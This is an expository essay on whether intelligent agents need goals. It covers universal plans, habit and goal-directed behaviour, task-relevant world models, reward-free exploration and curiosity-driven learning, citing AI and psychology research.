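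3. If anything is on top of this block, it moves the pile onto the table, one block at a time.
4. It puts the block in place on the new stack, moves the first marker up by one block, and repeats the process until it passes the top.

Blockhead doesn't need to determine which blocks are in the pile, so it doesn't distinguish most of the 10^56 arrangements. Chapman reported that it acts correctly in all of them. He also admitted that he had written it in a day for a trivial problem, and that its "visual system" read the blocks' positions from the program's data instead of an image.

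Blockhead shows that the number of situations isn't a decisive objection. It is also more flexible than a simple list of moves, because it copies whatever stack it finds in the right place. That stack is a target outside the circuit, like the destination slot in the town. But the procedure assumes that the table always has room to put blocks down. If the table is crowded, or an instruction forbids disturbing a certain tower, the 152 gates can't find another method. Chapman himself thought the best criticisms of Pengi, the larger system that Blockhead was based on, were that it worked in only one domain, didn't improve with practice and was blind to some kinds of novel situation. He regarded these as limits of Pengi, not of the approach, and hoped that learning from practice would overcome them.

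Ginsberg and Chapman disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Ginsberg agreed that approximate universal plans let an agent react extremely quickly, and he thought them entirely reasonable for activities such as walking or playing a video game. He didn't deny that an agent could prepare for every reasonably likely event. He objected that such an agent can't improve its answer by thinking for longer, and that if it never replans, choices made at the design stage limit it permanently. Chapman accepted that many tasks require making and using plans.

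A later analysis, *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, helps narrow the remaining disagreement. A universal plan that is complete in the strongest sense is trivial to construct if either memory or time is unlimited, because the designer can store every answer or the plan can work out each move from scratch. A plan that works out each move still counts as a rule from situations to actions, but it would contain a search for outcomes that satisfy the goal, and so a goal mechanism. The hard and interesting cases are those in which both memory and time are short.

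### Layers, and an agent that gets stuck

Another way to keep a robot small and quick is to divide its behaviour into layers. Several simple behaviours run at once, and a fixed arrangement determines which one controls the motors. *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* groups a 1986 design by the roboticist Rodney Brooks with Schoppers's plans, as architectures that rely less on central representation and search and respond more directly to the physical world.

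A robot can steer using two layers of fixed responses. One turns the wheels towards the brightest light, and the other takes over and turns them away whenever something is too close. The layers convert light and distance readings into wheel speeds. This robot will cross a crowded room to a lamp without a map, even if people move the chairs while it drives. But if the lamp is behind a U-shaped wall whose open side faces the robot, it will drive into the U, turn away from the wall, turn back towards the light, and repeat this until its battery runs out. To escape, it would have to drive away from the lamp for some time. A planner would take this detour because it can compare where the two routes lead, but nothing in the layered robot represents the benefit of a detour.

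Prudkov (2025), in *On the construction of artificial general intelligence*, built a simulated agent with a related problem. It moves in a square field with 200 objects, 50 of each of four colours. Red, green and yellow objects initially attract it with different strengths, and blue ones repel it. The agent usually senses five or six objects at once, and the pulls in different directions can trap it in a small area. Prudkov compares it to Buridan's ass, the donkey in the philosophical story that starves between two equally attractive meals. Objects vanish when the agent touches them, so the number of vanished objects roughly measures how much the agent gets around.

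Prudkov tested four versions of the agent, running each one 50 times for 15 minutes. The first version learned nothing. The second learned from touching objects. It learned to avoid red after touching red objects, and was supposed to learn to approach green after touching green ones. The third also adjusted its connections after moderate changes in its own activity. The fourth could do all of this, and it also added new artificial neurons whenever the activity of its middle layer changed sharply from one moment to the next. The new neurons copied most of their connections from the neurons that had changed least and got a few at random.

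| Version of the agent | Average number of objects touched, out of 200 | Share of these that were red |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 18.24 | 25% |
| Learning from touch | 10.02 | 20% |
| Learning from touch and from its own activity | 10.44 | 19% |
| The same, with new neurons | 61.36 | 22% |

The growing agent touched several times as many objects as the others. When Prudkov let it stay in one area for a long time and then moved it elsewhere by hand, it sometimes came back quickly, which he considers clearly goal-directed. This happened in about 10 percent of simulations, all of which had run for more than ten minutes and had more than 1,500 neurons in the middle layer. The ability disappeared when he switched off the growth of new neurons. He infers that the agent builds goal-directed processes by making its own structure more coherent, and that the same mechanism gets it out of traps.

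The results show much less than this. The agent touched fewer objects with ordinary learning than with no learning, so the growing version beat some weak competitors. None of the four versions tests the simpler explanation that any steady disturbance would get the agent unstuck. An agent that received a random push whenever it stopped making progress might have done just as well. The growing agent was also slightly worse than the other learners at avoiding red, the one thing all three had learned to avoid.

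The agent's return journeys are more interesting, but Prudkov doesn't know how it finds its way back, and nobody has located a target inside it. Returning doesn't show that it has one, since a marble also returns to the bottom of its bowl when somebody moves it. The agent may have a goal in the loose sense that an observer could describe its behavior that way, but it isn't designed to predict or rank outcomes. Prudkov calls the model "absolutely illustrative" and says he meant only to show that his approach could be implemented.

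A more common remedy for traps is to put a planner on top of the reflexes. Nils Nilsson suggested that one of the actions in a universal plan could be "plan". Ginsberg agreed that this would avoid the problem, but pointed out that the universal plan would then be only a store of ready-made answers. Chapman disliked such hybrids because he thought they combined the slowness of planning with the short-sightedness of reflexes. Robot builders still built them. In one design from the 1990s, quick reactive skills handle movement and obstacles, a planner works out longer courses of action, and a program between them switches the skills on and off.

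### Habits and goals in animals

Animals seem to have a similar mixture. Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, quoted in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, borrows psychology's distinction between habits and goal-directed behaviour. A stimulus triggers habits more or less automatically, while goal-directed behaviour depends on knowing how valuable the goals are and how actions lead to consequences. The textbook matches habits to model-free systems, which learn only from direct experience and usually store just a policy or a set of values. It matches goal-directed behaviour to model-based systems, which also build a model of their surroundings and learn from simulated experience with it.

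The textbook illustrates this with a rat in a maze that has different rewards in different places. In a simplified version, the left arm of the maze has always contained cheese, which the rat values at 4, and the right arm has always contained grain, which it values at 3. A model-free rat has stored "left, 4" and "right, 3", so it goes left. A model-based rat has stored that left leads to cheese and right leads to grain, along with how much it values each food. It also goes left, so the two rats behave identically, as the two tic-tac-toe players did.

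Then, somewhere outside the maze, cheese makes both rats ill, and its value to them falls to zero. The model-based rat turns right on its next run because it works out the value of turning left from the new value of cheese. The model-free rat still has a stored value of 4 for turning left, so it goes left. That value can't change until the rat finds the cheese there again. If each visit moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards what the rat actually gets, it falls to 3.6, then 3.24, then 2.92, and the rat turns right only after these three trips. The first choice after the change, before the rat can learn anything new in the maze, therefore reveals which method it uses.

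Psychologists call this kind of test outcome devaluation. In its best-known result, overtrained rats keep working for food they no longer want. Rats with less training tend to stop, so rats are capable of goal-directed behaviour, but long practice seems to transfer control from that process to habit.

That transfer may be sensible. In a comment on the post, Shah notes that model-free systems often need more experience than model-based ones but end up performing better. When a rat has made only a few runs, a model lets it learn more from each one, since a single discovery about a passage changes the value of every route through it. After hundreds of runs the stored values are accurate, and using them is quick and avoids any mistakes in the model. If the value of food rarely changes suddenly, the habit will nearly always be right. It fails when something important changes after a long stable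 period, as with the closed bridge.

Habits, however, are not a clear example of goal-free behaviour. A rat that compares "left, 4" with "right, 3" is ranking its actions by how well they have turned out, which puts it closer to a goal mechanism than to the table of turns. But it has no record that the 4 stands for cheese, so it can't lower the number when cheese goes bad. A rat that had stored only "go left" wouldn't even have a number to correct. So a fixed response can lose flexibility in stages, as the animal retains fewer of the reasons for it.

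### Can a policy be broad enough?

Today's learned policies aren't small tables, so they may be less rigid than the fixed responses in these examples. Shah objects that some powerful model-free systems seem fairly goal-directed. He mentions OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which learned to play complicated video games, and the board-game program AlphaZero when it runs without its search. He thinks there is a smooth spectrum between habit and goal-directed thought, though he knows people who think intelligence and generalisation require something like search.

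Experience across a wide range of situations makes a policy more flexible, because it can treat a new situation like similar ones it has already met, but its range still has limits. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah remarks that OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself, so it had probably never seen an opponent stand still to turn invisible and would probably respond badly. This was a prediction, not a test result, but people can make such predictions about a policy once they know how it learned.

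A designer could try to remove the limit by including the changes in the input. For the town with two bridges, the policy would receive the destination and an up-to-date map showing any closed bridge, then output a single move. But there are 180 pairs of neighbouring cells, and if the way between each pair can be open or closed, there are 2^180 possible maps, or about 1.5 × 10^54. Training could cover only a tiny fraction of them. If the policy still found good routes on maps that were not in its training, it would have to be working out those routes somehow.

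This wouldn't immediately show that the policy compares outcomes. Blockhead handles even more situations with 152 gates and no search, and the right-hand rule gets out of a vast number of mazes. Both succeed because a simple local rule suits their problem. In Blockhead's case, for example, a block on top of the one you want can always go on the table. Finding a short route is different because whether a car should turn north or south at its first junction can depend on a bridge nine cells away, so a good first move has to reflect where each direction eventually leads. A network might calculate this in a form that looks nothing like a planner's search, and an engineer who inspected it might not recognise the calculation. But if the network selects the move by working out which direction gets the car to its destination sooner, it has a goal mechanism, even though its designers wrote only a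 policy.

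## Building a world model: how goals decide what to keep

A route planner's map shows streets and junctions but not the colours of the front doors. The map would be just as accurate with the colours, but the mapmaker left them out because drivers don't need them. So although the map doesn't rank anything, its contents reflect a purpose. A machine that builds its own world model also has to leave things out, and it's unclear whether anything other than a goal could determine what to omit.

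### What a limited memory should forget

Information theory measures facts in bits. A wall that is equally likely to be any of eight colours takes 3 bits to record, because three yes-or-no questions identify the colour. A door that is locked one time in ten takes 0.47 bits on average, because a record of many such doors has to list only the few locked ones. If a memory holds fewer bits than the facts need, different facts have to share a code, as *Synergy Makes Direct Perception Inefficient* explains, and nothing can tell them apart afterwards.

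Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, worked out how small a memory can be if some errors are acceptable. Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, started from a table of costs, one for each way of mistaking one thing for another. In modern notation:

R(D) = the minimum of I(X; X̂), over all ways of storing X for which the average of d(X, X̂) is at most D

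- X is the fact, and X̂ is what the memory gives back.
- d(X, X̂) is the distortion, the cost of getting X̂ back when the truth was X.
- I(X; X̂) is the number of bits that X̂ provides about X.
- D is the highest average distortion that is acceptable.
- R(D) is the least information that keeps the average distortion within D.

The formula works with any table of error penalties, d, and doesn't determine which one to use. *Efficient coding in the economics of human brain connectomics* notes that the choice of d "implicitly determines the relevant and irrelevant features of a signal". For example, a compressed photograph should resemble the original if people will look at it, but may need to preserve only the classification if its only use is for a machine to classify what it shows. *Balancing the Encoder and Decoder Complexity in Image Compression for Classification* describes this difference.

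Suppose a robot looks round a room before the lights go out. The walls are one of eight equally likely colours, and the door is locked one time in ten. When the door is locked, the only way out is the window, and the robot has time to try only one exit. Both facts take 3.47 bits, but the robot's memory holds only three.

If the robot's standard is to be as certain as possible about the room, it should remember the colour. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, while remembering only whether the door is locked would leave 3 bits. If the robot has to get out, it should remember whether the door is locked. A robot that remembers only the colour will always try the door, and will pick the wrong exit one time in ten.

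For the robot that has to leave, let the distortion be 1 for a wrong exit and 0 for a right one. Then, for D up to 0.1:

R(D) = H(0.1) − H(D)

H(p) is the number of bits in a yes-or-no fact that is true with probability p. By the formula, which doesn't include the colour, the robot needs 0.47 bits to be right every time, 0.18 bits to be wrong one time in twenty, and none to be wrong one time in ten.

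The robot can always choose the right exit without forgetting the colour completely, though. Its three binary digits have eight settings, so it can reserve one for "locked" and use the other seven for the colours of unlocked rooms, with two colours sharing a setting. Its best guess at the colour will then be right four times in five. The remaining uncertainty is 0.53 bits, compared with 0.47 if it stores only the colour, so a pure predictor should still store only the colour, by a small margin. If the robot could pool its memory over many rooms, this difference would vanish, because any 3 bits out of the 3.47 leave the same uncertainty. A standard that counts bits gives no priority to the fraction of a bit that the exit depends on.

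### Accurate models that control badly

A model-based learning system usually trains its model to predict accurately, then uses that model to collect reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call the gap between these two aims objective mismatch. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot, then compared each model's accuracy with the reward a planner earned by using it. The planner tended to earn more with models that were more accurate on data from expert performances, but there was no clear trend when they measured accuracy over the whole range of possible situations.

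They also took a model with which the planner scored 176 on the cart task, close to the maximum of 180, and searched for small changes that would lower the score without making the model less accurate. Changing only its last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, cut the score to 98 and slightly improved accuracy. The planned movements hardly differed except at one moment, when a small error in the model led the planner to push the cart wrongly.

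This was a deliberate search for a bad model, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. A model without errors would have no mismatch, but a limited model will have errors somewhere, and average accuracy is a poor guide to whether they are harmless.

Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to accuracy near the best known course of action. This helped when there was little training data, but it requires already knowing the best course. Training only on situations very close to that course also made the planner worse, because the model was no use once the cart strayed from it. Too narrow a standard of relevance also hurts performance on new tasks. A model trained while the planner kept the cart near one position worked for nearby positions, but did worse for positions further away, where the cart had seldom been.

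*Value equivalence* makes the idea of a model built for its use exact. Many planners judge a policy by repeatedly updating their estimates of how good each state is:

new value of s = average of [r + γ × v(s′)]

Here s is the present state, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, v(s′) is the current estimate of its value, and γ is a number below 1 that gives the future less weight. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call two models value equivalent if they give the same updates for every policy and every set of values that the planner will use.

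For example, suppose a faulty lift stops at the red floor half the time and the blue floor half the time, and both floors are worth 6. A model in which the lift always stops at the red floor is false, but it gives the lift the correct value, so the planner loses nothing by using it. If the task changes so that the red floor is worth 10 and the blue floor 2, the lift is still worth 6 on average, but under the false model it is worth 10. To value the lift correctly, the planner now needs to know how often it stops at each floor, which it could safely ignore in the first task.

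Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable models shrinks as the planner needs to handle more policies and values, until only the perfect model is left. The town of 100 cells and four moves shows how fast. A model that allows for any chance of ending up in any cell contains 100 × 4 × 99 = 39,600 free numbers. With m independent policies and k independent sets of values, and with the rewards known, the number that can still vary is at most:

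100 × (400 − mk)

Four policies, one for each direction, and 50 sets of values leave at most 20,000 free numbers. With 100 sets of values, none remain.

This result supports both sides. A system with one task can discard a great deal, and its goal determines what. But a general intelligence has to be ready for a very wide range of tasks, which together may require it to keep nearly everything. In that case, its goals would do little to determine what it keeps.

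A real system can't keep everything, so it has to accept some error. In simulated rooms, a simple catching game and the cart task, Grimm and colleagues found that models trained for value equivalence led to better control than models trained for accuracy, especially when the models had little capacity. For environments too complicated for an agent to represent, *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam, 2022) connects value equivalence to Shannon's theory by using the task to define the distortion in his formula. The method finds either the simplest model that keeps the loss of reward within a chosen limit, or the best model that fits a given capacity.

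### Simplifying for the task at hand

A general system could also keep a broad store of knowledge and simplify it afresh for each task. People seem to do this. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked people to steer a dot through mazes that were visible in full, and tested which obstacles they took into account. Their theory gives each simplified picture c of the maze a value:

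value of c = U(plan made with c) − number of obstacles in c

U measures how well the plan works in the real maze, minus one point for each step. If ignoring an obstacle would make the journey five steps longer, including it adds five points and subtracts one. Including an obstacle in a corner that no sensible route goes near subtracts a point and adds nothing, so the planner should leave it out.

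In the first experiment, 161 people each went through 12 mazes with seven obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The theory predicted the ratings, but people might just notice what is close to their path. Other mazes therefore included obstacles that were far from the best path but important for finding it, such as those blocking a tempting alternative. People saw two positions and had to say which one had contained an obstacle. The theory again predicted which obstacles they remembered.

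New participants then saw the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task, and others followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route without having to plan it. Looking and moving did not fully explain what the planners had remembered. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them, and people tended to uncover those that mattered for the route. Ho and colleagues also compared their theory with ten other explanations, including that people search through routes in the full maze and remember whatever they come across. For all nine measures, removing their theory from the combined statistical model reduced its fit the most or second most.

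This is good evidence that a goal determines what people represent, at least when somebody gives them the goal and the maze is small. It doesn't explain how people choose what to represent. To find the best simplification, Ho and colleagues tried all 128 subsets of the seven obstacles, made a plan with each and tested the plan in the full maze. A person who could do that wouldn't need to simplify, so people must use a method that takes less computation. Ho and colleagues leave open what that method is. It could be a fixed rule, such as checking first for obstacles between the dot and its destination. Even this rule uses the destination, although it doesn't compare the outcomes of different simplifications.

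The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed a machine with a part for this job. Meta AI describes six modules, one of which, the configurator, performs executive control. Given a task, it adjusts the other modules before they start work:

1. The perception module estimates the state of the world, and the configurator can set it to extract what the task requires.
2. The world model predicts what would follow from possible actions, in whatever terms suit the task.
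3. The cost module measures how bad the predicted results are.
4. The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost.

*Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) uses a journey from New York University to Paris to show why a planner needs several levels of detail. At the top level, the planner considers airlines and the distance to Paris. One level down, the objective is to reduce the distance to the airport, so the choice between a taxi and a train matters. Below that, the planner has to get out of the building and into the street, where traffic and obstacles matter. A model that included all these details at once would be unworkable for choosing an airline.

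The configurator is a design proposal, so it isn't evidence that intelligence needs such a part. In LeCun's design, the goal affects perception and prediction as well as action, so without a goal these modules would have no task to adjust to. But the configurator can only select from what the system has already learned. If the robot in the dark room never stored any information about the lock, no setting of its modules will recover it. The system therefore has to learn broadly first, and in LeCun's design it does this mostly by predicting its sensory input, not by pursuing a task.

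### Learning before there is a use

Rats can do something similar. *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (Tolman and Honzik, 1930) describes three groups of hungry rats that ran through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found food only from the eleventh day on. For the first ten days, the third group made about as many wrong turns as the group that never found food. On the twelfth day, after finding food only once, it made about as few as the group that had been fed all along.

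One meal couldn't have taught the rats every turn in the maze. They must already have learned the layout, and the food gave them a reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning. It contradicts the idea that an animal learns only what serves its present task, because on the tenth day the experimenters had still given the rats no reason to reach the end of the maze.

The rats did have goals, however. They were hungry, and they may also have been curious and wanted to get out. Even the rats that never got food improved a little, perhaps because someone took them out of the maze when they reached the end. Evolution had also given them brains that record places and passages, so they didn't have to work out from scratch that turns mattered. The experiment shows that an animal can build a model without being guided by the goal it later uses the model for, but it can't show that a mind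 with no goals at all would build one.

For a machine, broad prediction can play the same part. The system keeps whatever helps it predict its future inputs, as a language model does when it learns to predict the next word. This standard needs no task, and it lets the system discard a good deal. The system can store just one of two details that always occur together, and it can drop any detail that never affects later inputs.

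A generative video model has to predict every detail of the next frame, including irrelevant ones. LeCun prefers a *joint-embedding* method, which turns the present and the future into abstract descriptions and trains the system to predict the second description from the first. If the system were trained only to predict, it could always succeed by describing everything identically, so the training also rewards descriptions that contain a lot of information. Training therefore favors details that are both informative and predictable, without involving a task.

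That is a real standard of relevance, but as with the weather watcher's forecasts, the things that can be predicted aren't always the things that matter. Whether the next car at a crossing will stop may be hard to predict, but a pedestrian still has to take it into account. LeCun allows for this by adding variables that represent what the system can't infer from the present, though the training is also designed to limit how much information they hold.

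The main cost of broad prediction is capacity. Suppose a room contains 100 independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and a later task will depend on five of them. A system that knows the task in advance needs 5 bits. A system that doesn't know the task needs 100 bits to be sure of having the right facts. With less, bit-counting gives no reason to choose one fact over another, so assume that the system keeps a random selection:

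| Facts that the memory holds, out of 100 | Chance that it has all five |
|---|---|
| 50 | 3% |
| 90 | 58% |
| 99 | 95% |
| 100 | 100% |

In this example, half the capacity barely helps, and full capacity removes the problem. Real facts are easier to store because they depend on one another. If 20 underlying facts determined all 100, a predictor with 20 bits could keep everything. It would also find those 20 without knowing the task, because they reduce uncertainty the most. For example, a person who has learned how locks work doesn't need to remember separately every door that opened with a key.

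A broad model also needs a lot of data. In *system identification*, an older engineering practice, engineers measure a machine over its whole range of behaviour, then fit one model that they can use for any task. Lambert and colleagues point out that this assumes a virtually unlimited supply of data. For the cart and pole, they could cover the range with a grid of 16,807 points, seven values for each of five quantities. A machine with 20 quantities would need 7^20 points, or about 8 × 10^16. In the cart experiments, thousands of extra movements unrelated to the task also slowed learning.

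So scarcity, the first premise of the argument for goals, is strongest when memory is small, data is hard to get and the facts have little structure in common. As capacity grows, a system can store the lock as well as the colour and no longer has to choose which to forget. This weakens the argument about memory, but it doesn't settle whether intelligence as a whole needs goals. A large memory is slow to search. Ho's participants simplified mazes that they could see in full because they were limited in how much they could plan with, and more storage would not have changed that. A larger memory also doesn't help with facts that the system never observed because it was looking elsewhere.

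### Competence with many goals requires a model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) also prove a relation in the opposite direction, that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. They present this as an answer to Rodney Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model and whose layered robots were meant to work without such a model.

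Their agent is a policy that takes the history so far and a goal, and outputs an action. A goal can have several stages, such as reaching one place and then another, and it can offer alternatives. A maintenance robot, for instance, might have to repair a machine or else find an engineer and report the fault. Suppose the agent handles all goals of up to n stages, and its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Then anyone who can observe its choices can work out the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most:

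√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle 11 stages, 0.07 for 101 stages and 0.02 for 1,001.

The method is to offer the agent a choice and observe which option it picks. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30 percent of pushes. We ask the agent to aim for one of two results from 100 pushes, that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times, and to signal its choice with its first action. A competent agent picks "more than k" when k is 10 and "at most k" when k is 50. It should switch at around k = 30, which reveals the 30 percent. We don't have to look inside the agent, and the method works regardless of how the agent learned.

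Richens and colleagues tested a version of this on simulated environments with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem doesn't extend to agents that only have to achieve immediate results, because Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at such goals while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. An agent that only has to choose the likelier of two immediate results doesn't need the exact probabilities.

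The theorem shows that a system that succeeds at many goals must have a world model, but not that a system with a world model must have goals. Similarly, everyone who can give directions to any address in a town knows the town, but someone can know the town without ever giving directions. Richens and colleagues mention proposals for passive oracles, which are essentially world models and not agents.

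The goals in the proof are also inputs, like the route planner's destinations, so the result doesn't require the agent to have a goal of its own. The proof shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The agent may not have separate parts for modelling the world and choosing actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that "world model" is still a loose term, and describes ways to do both in a single system of conditional prediction.

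The theorem also leaves out the problem that the robot had in the dark room. It assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, and that somebody has already drawn up a finite list of states and decided whether wall colours belong on it. Even within that list, an agent can miss rare events. For a transition that happens one time in a hundred, with 101 stages and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is 0.015. This is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still be competent by this measure.

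## Gathering information when no task is given

Suppose a log of a house's electrical equipment shows the hall light and the heating pump coming on together every evening. The light switch may also control the pump, or a timer may start both. Both explanations predict the same log, so another ten years of entries would not help to choose between them. Someone in the house could find out by switching on the light at noon and listening for the pump.

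Switching on the light at noon is an intervention, which means setting something by hand instead of leaving it to its usual causes. A system that learns from a fixed record can't intervene, so it depends on what the record contains. A system that chooses what to observe can look for the missing fact, but it needs some other way to choose when it has no task to guide it.

### Learning from other people's experiments

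A reader can learn more from records if somebody intervened while making them. If an electrician had written "switched on hall light at noon, pump stayed off", anyone could learn what the switch did without touching it. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a system can learn from such records alone how to experiment.

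Each episode had five variables, A to E, linked by a new random network of causes. An expert program set each variable in turn and observed what changed. It then received the name of one variable and chose the intervention that would raise that variable the most. The agent learned only by imitating recordings of this expert, and in all of them D had no effect on E, even indirectly. In the test, D affected E strongly, and the agent had to do its own experiments. It discovered the link, used it when asked to raise E, and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the best ones than to those of simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value so far.

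The agent still had to intervene during the test. It had learned how to experiment from the recordings, but it couldn't work out how the variables in a new system affected one another just by watching them. Lampinen and colleagues found something similar with Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. After four worked examples with explanations, Chinchilla could find out by experiment which feature of an object mattered, even when that feature had never been the answer in the examples. These were small problems, with few variables and few possible experiments.

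The expert didn't need to rank outcomes, because it tried every variable once in a fixed order. So a goal-free rule can gather useful information, at least in a small world. In a larger one, the number of trials can grow quickly. Thirty switches that work separately take 30 trials, but if every combination might have its own effect, there are 2^30, or more than a billion, combinations to test. In another experiment with ten variables, the agent received a cue showing which five were relevant and learned to test only those, but the cue came from somebody who already knew which variables could matter.

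### The price of preparing for every task

Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much more an agent has to explore if it doesn't know its task. Their agent first moves around an unknown environment without receiving any reward. Then it stops exploring, someone gives it a reward function, and it has to find a nearly optimal policy using only the data it has collected. To be ready for every possible reward function, it needs a number of episodes that grows at least as fast as:

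S²AH² / ε²

If the agent knows the reward function from the start, the number grows roughly as SAH² / ε².

- S is the number of states that the environment can be in.
- A is the number of actions that the agent can choose from.
- H is the number of steps in an episode, after which the agent starts again.
- ε is the amount by which the agent's expected total reward may fall short of the best possible, when each step pays between 0 and 1.

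Leaving aside constants and logarithms, preparing for every task takes S times as many episodes as preparing for one known task, where S is the number of states. In an environment with 1,000 states, if a day of exploring is enough for one known task, preparing for all tasks takes about 1,000 days, or nearly three years.

An example shows where the extra factor comes from. A button sends the agent to one of 1,000 equally likely rooms. The agent doesn't know the probabilities, so it estimates them by pressing the button repeatedly. If someone has marked 500 rooms in advance, the agent only has to estimate how often it lands in a marked room. Its errors about individual rooms mostly cancel out, and 25 presses give a typical error of 0.1. But a guarantee for every reward function also has to cover the case where someone marks the rooms afterwards and picks exactly those whose probability the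 agent has overestimated. The errors then add up, and it takes about 16,000 presses to bring the total down to 0.1.

The bound is for the worst environments, so many environments would need less exploration. It also assumes that the agent can recognise every state, and that learning about one state reveals nothing about the others. The agent must be ready for any reward function, however strange.

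Having to be ready for every reward function greatly increases the exploration an agent needs. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, considered a limited list of possible reward functions, fixed in advance but hidden from the agent while it explores. They showed that about SAH³ / ε² episodes are enough when ε is small, which is essentially as few as an agent needs when it knows its reward function. (The power of H is higher because they let the environment's rules vary from step to step.) For the same kind of environment, Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that being ready for every reward function takes at least the order of S²AH³ / ε² episodes. An agent can therefore avoid the extra factor of S if it only has to prepare for a moderate number of possible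 tasks, even if it doesn't know which one it will get.

Structure in the environment can remove the need for extra data, just as it reduced the need for memory. If d known features linearly determine where each action leads, the amount of data needed depends on d instead of S. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that this amount then grows with d at the same rate whether or not the task is known in advance.

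This work on "reward-free" exploration still relies on many goals. An agent that moves at random can take exponentially long to reach a distant part of its environment. Suppose a corridor has 20 doors, each with four handles, and any wrong handle sends the agent back to the start. An agent choosing at random would need about 4^20 attempts, or roughly a trillion, to get through. Jin and colleagues avoid this by having their algorithm create its own rewards. For each state and each step, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and learns a policy for getting there. It then uses these policies to collect its data. With 1,000 states and 20 steps, the algorithm creates 20,000 goals.

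### Rewarding surprise

An agent that learns from camera images can't list its states and visit them one by one. Researchers often give it an intrinsic objective instead, a standard such as novelty or information gain that drives behaviour without any outside task. The best-known version rewards the agent when its predictions fail:

reward = −log p(next observation | present observation, action)

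The agent gets more reward for observations to which it had assigned a lower probability. As its predictions improve, familiar places yield less reward, so it moves on.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested curious agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents never received the game score or a signal that a game had ended. They predicted a condensed description of the next screen rather than every pixel. With the better of two kinds of description, they scored higher than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. A curious agent also completed several levels of Super Mario Bros.

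In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Each broken brick makes the pattern more complicated and harder to predict, so a curious agent collects points as a by-product. It also avoids losing, because losing brings back the original wall, which it has seen many times.

In some games, the curious agents did worse than random play, which is already a low standard. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity suits games because their designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next. Curiosity may therefore work less well in places that weren't designed this way, such as a warehouse or a desert.

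This kind of curiosity fails when the environment is noisy. Each toss of a fair coin gives the agent one bit of surprise, however well it understands the coin, while a corridor it has learned gives almost none. The agent will therefore keep tossing the coin forever. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a television showing random static. The problem is worse when the agent can produce the noise itself, as Burda and colleagues showed by putting a television that the agent controlled in a maze.

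An agent can get stuck on its own movements as well as on noise. Hadi's write-up of a talk, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, describes a simulated swimmer with the same kind of reward. It twitched its joints on the spot and never went near a ball it could have played with. The twitching produced enough prediction error in the swimmer's world model that nothing pushed it to try anything more interesting.

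### Rewarding what the agent learns

A better objective would reward surprise only when the agent learns from it. If θ stands for whatever the agent is uncertain about and o for the observation it is about to make, the expected information gain is:

H(θ) − average of H(θ | o)

H is uncertainty in bits, so this is the uncertainty before the observation minus the average uncertainty after it. If the two explanations of the heating pump are equally likely, the agent gains one bit by flicking the switch at noon and nothing by reading another year of the log. It also gains nothing by tossing a coin it knows to be fair.

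The exact calculation is usually too hard, so engineers approximate it. One method trains several world models and rewards the agent for going where their predictions disagree. When the agent watches random static, the models' predictions eventually converge on the average, and the reward disappears. Another method rewards changes in prediction error, since error that stays high suggests there is nothing to learn.

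*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists the noisy television as a trap for information gain. In its example, the viewer doesn't know that the static is random and keeps watching in case it contains a hidden message. Whether an agent gets trapped this way depends on which possibilities it considers. It will come to accept that the static is noise if its models include pure noise, but it may never stop watching if it can always think of another code to test.

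Even a perfect calculation of information gain would give every bit equal weight, so the robot that had to leave a room would still look at the wall colours before the lock.

Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, compared simulated fish driven by several objectives with real young zebrafish held by the head in virtual reality. When the real fish's tail movements stopped affecting the scene, they struggled, gave up, and after a while tried again. Simulated fish driven by prediction error, disagreement between models or learning progress settled into one constant behaviour, such as swimming at full power or doing nothing.

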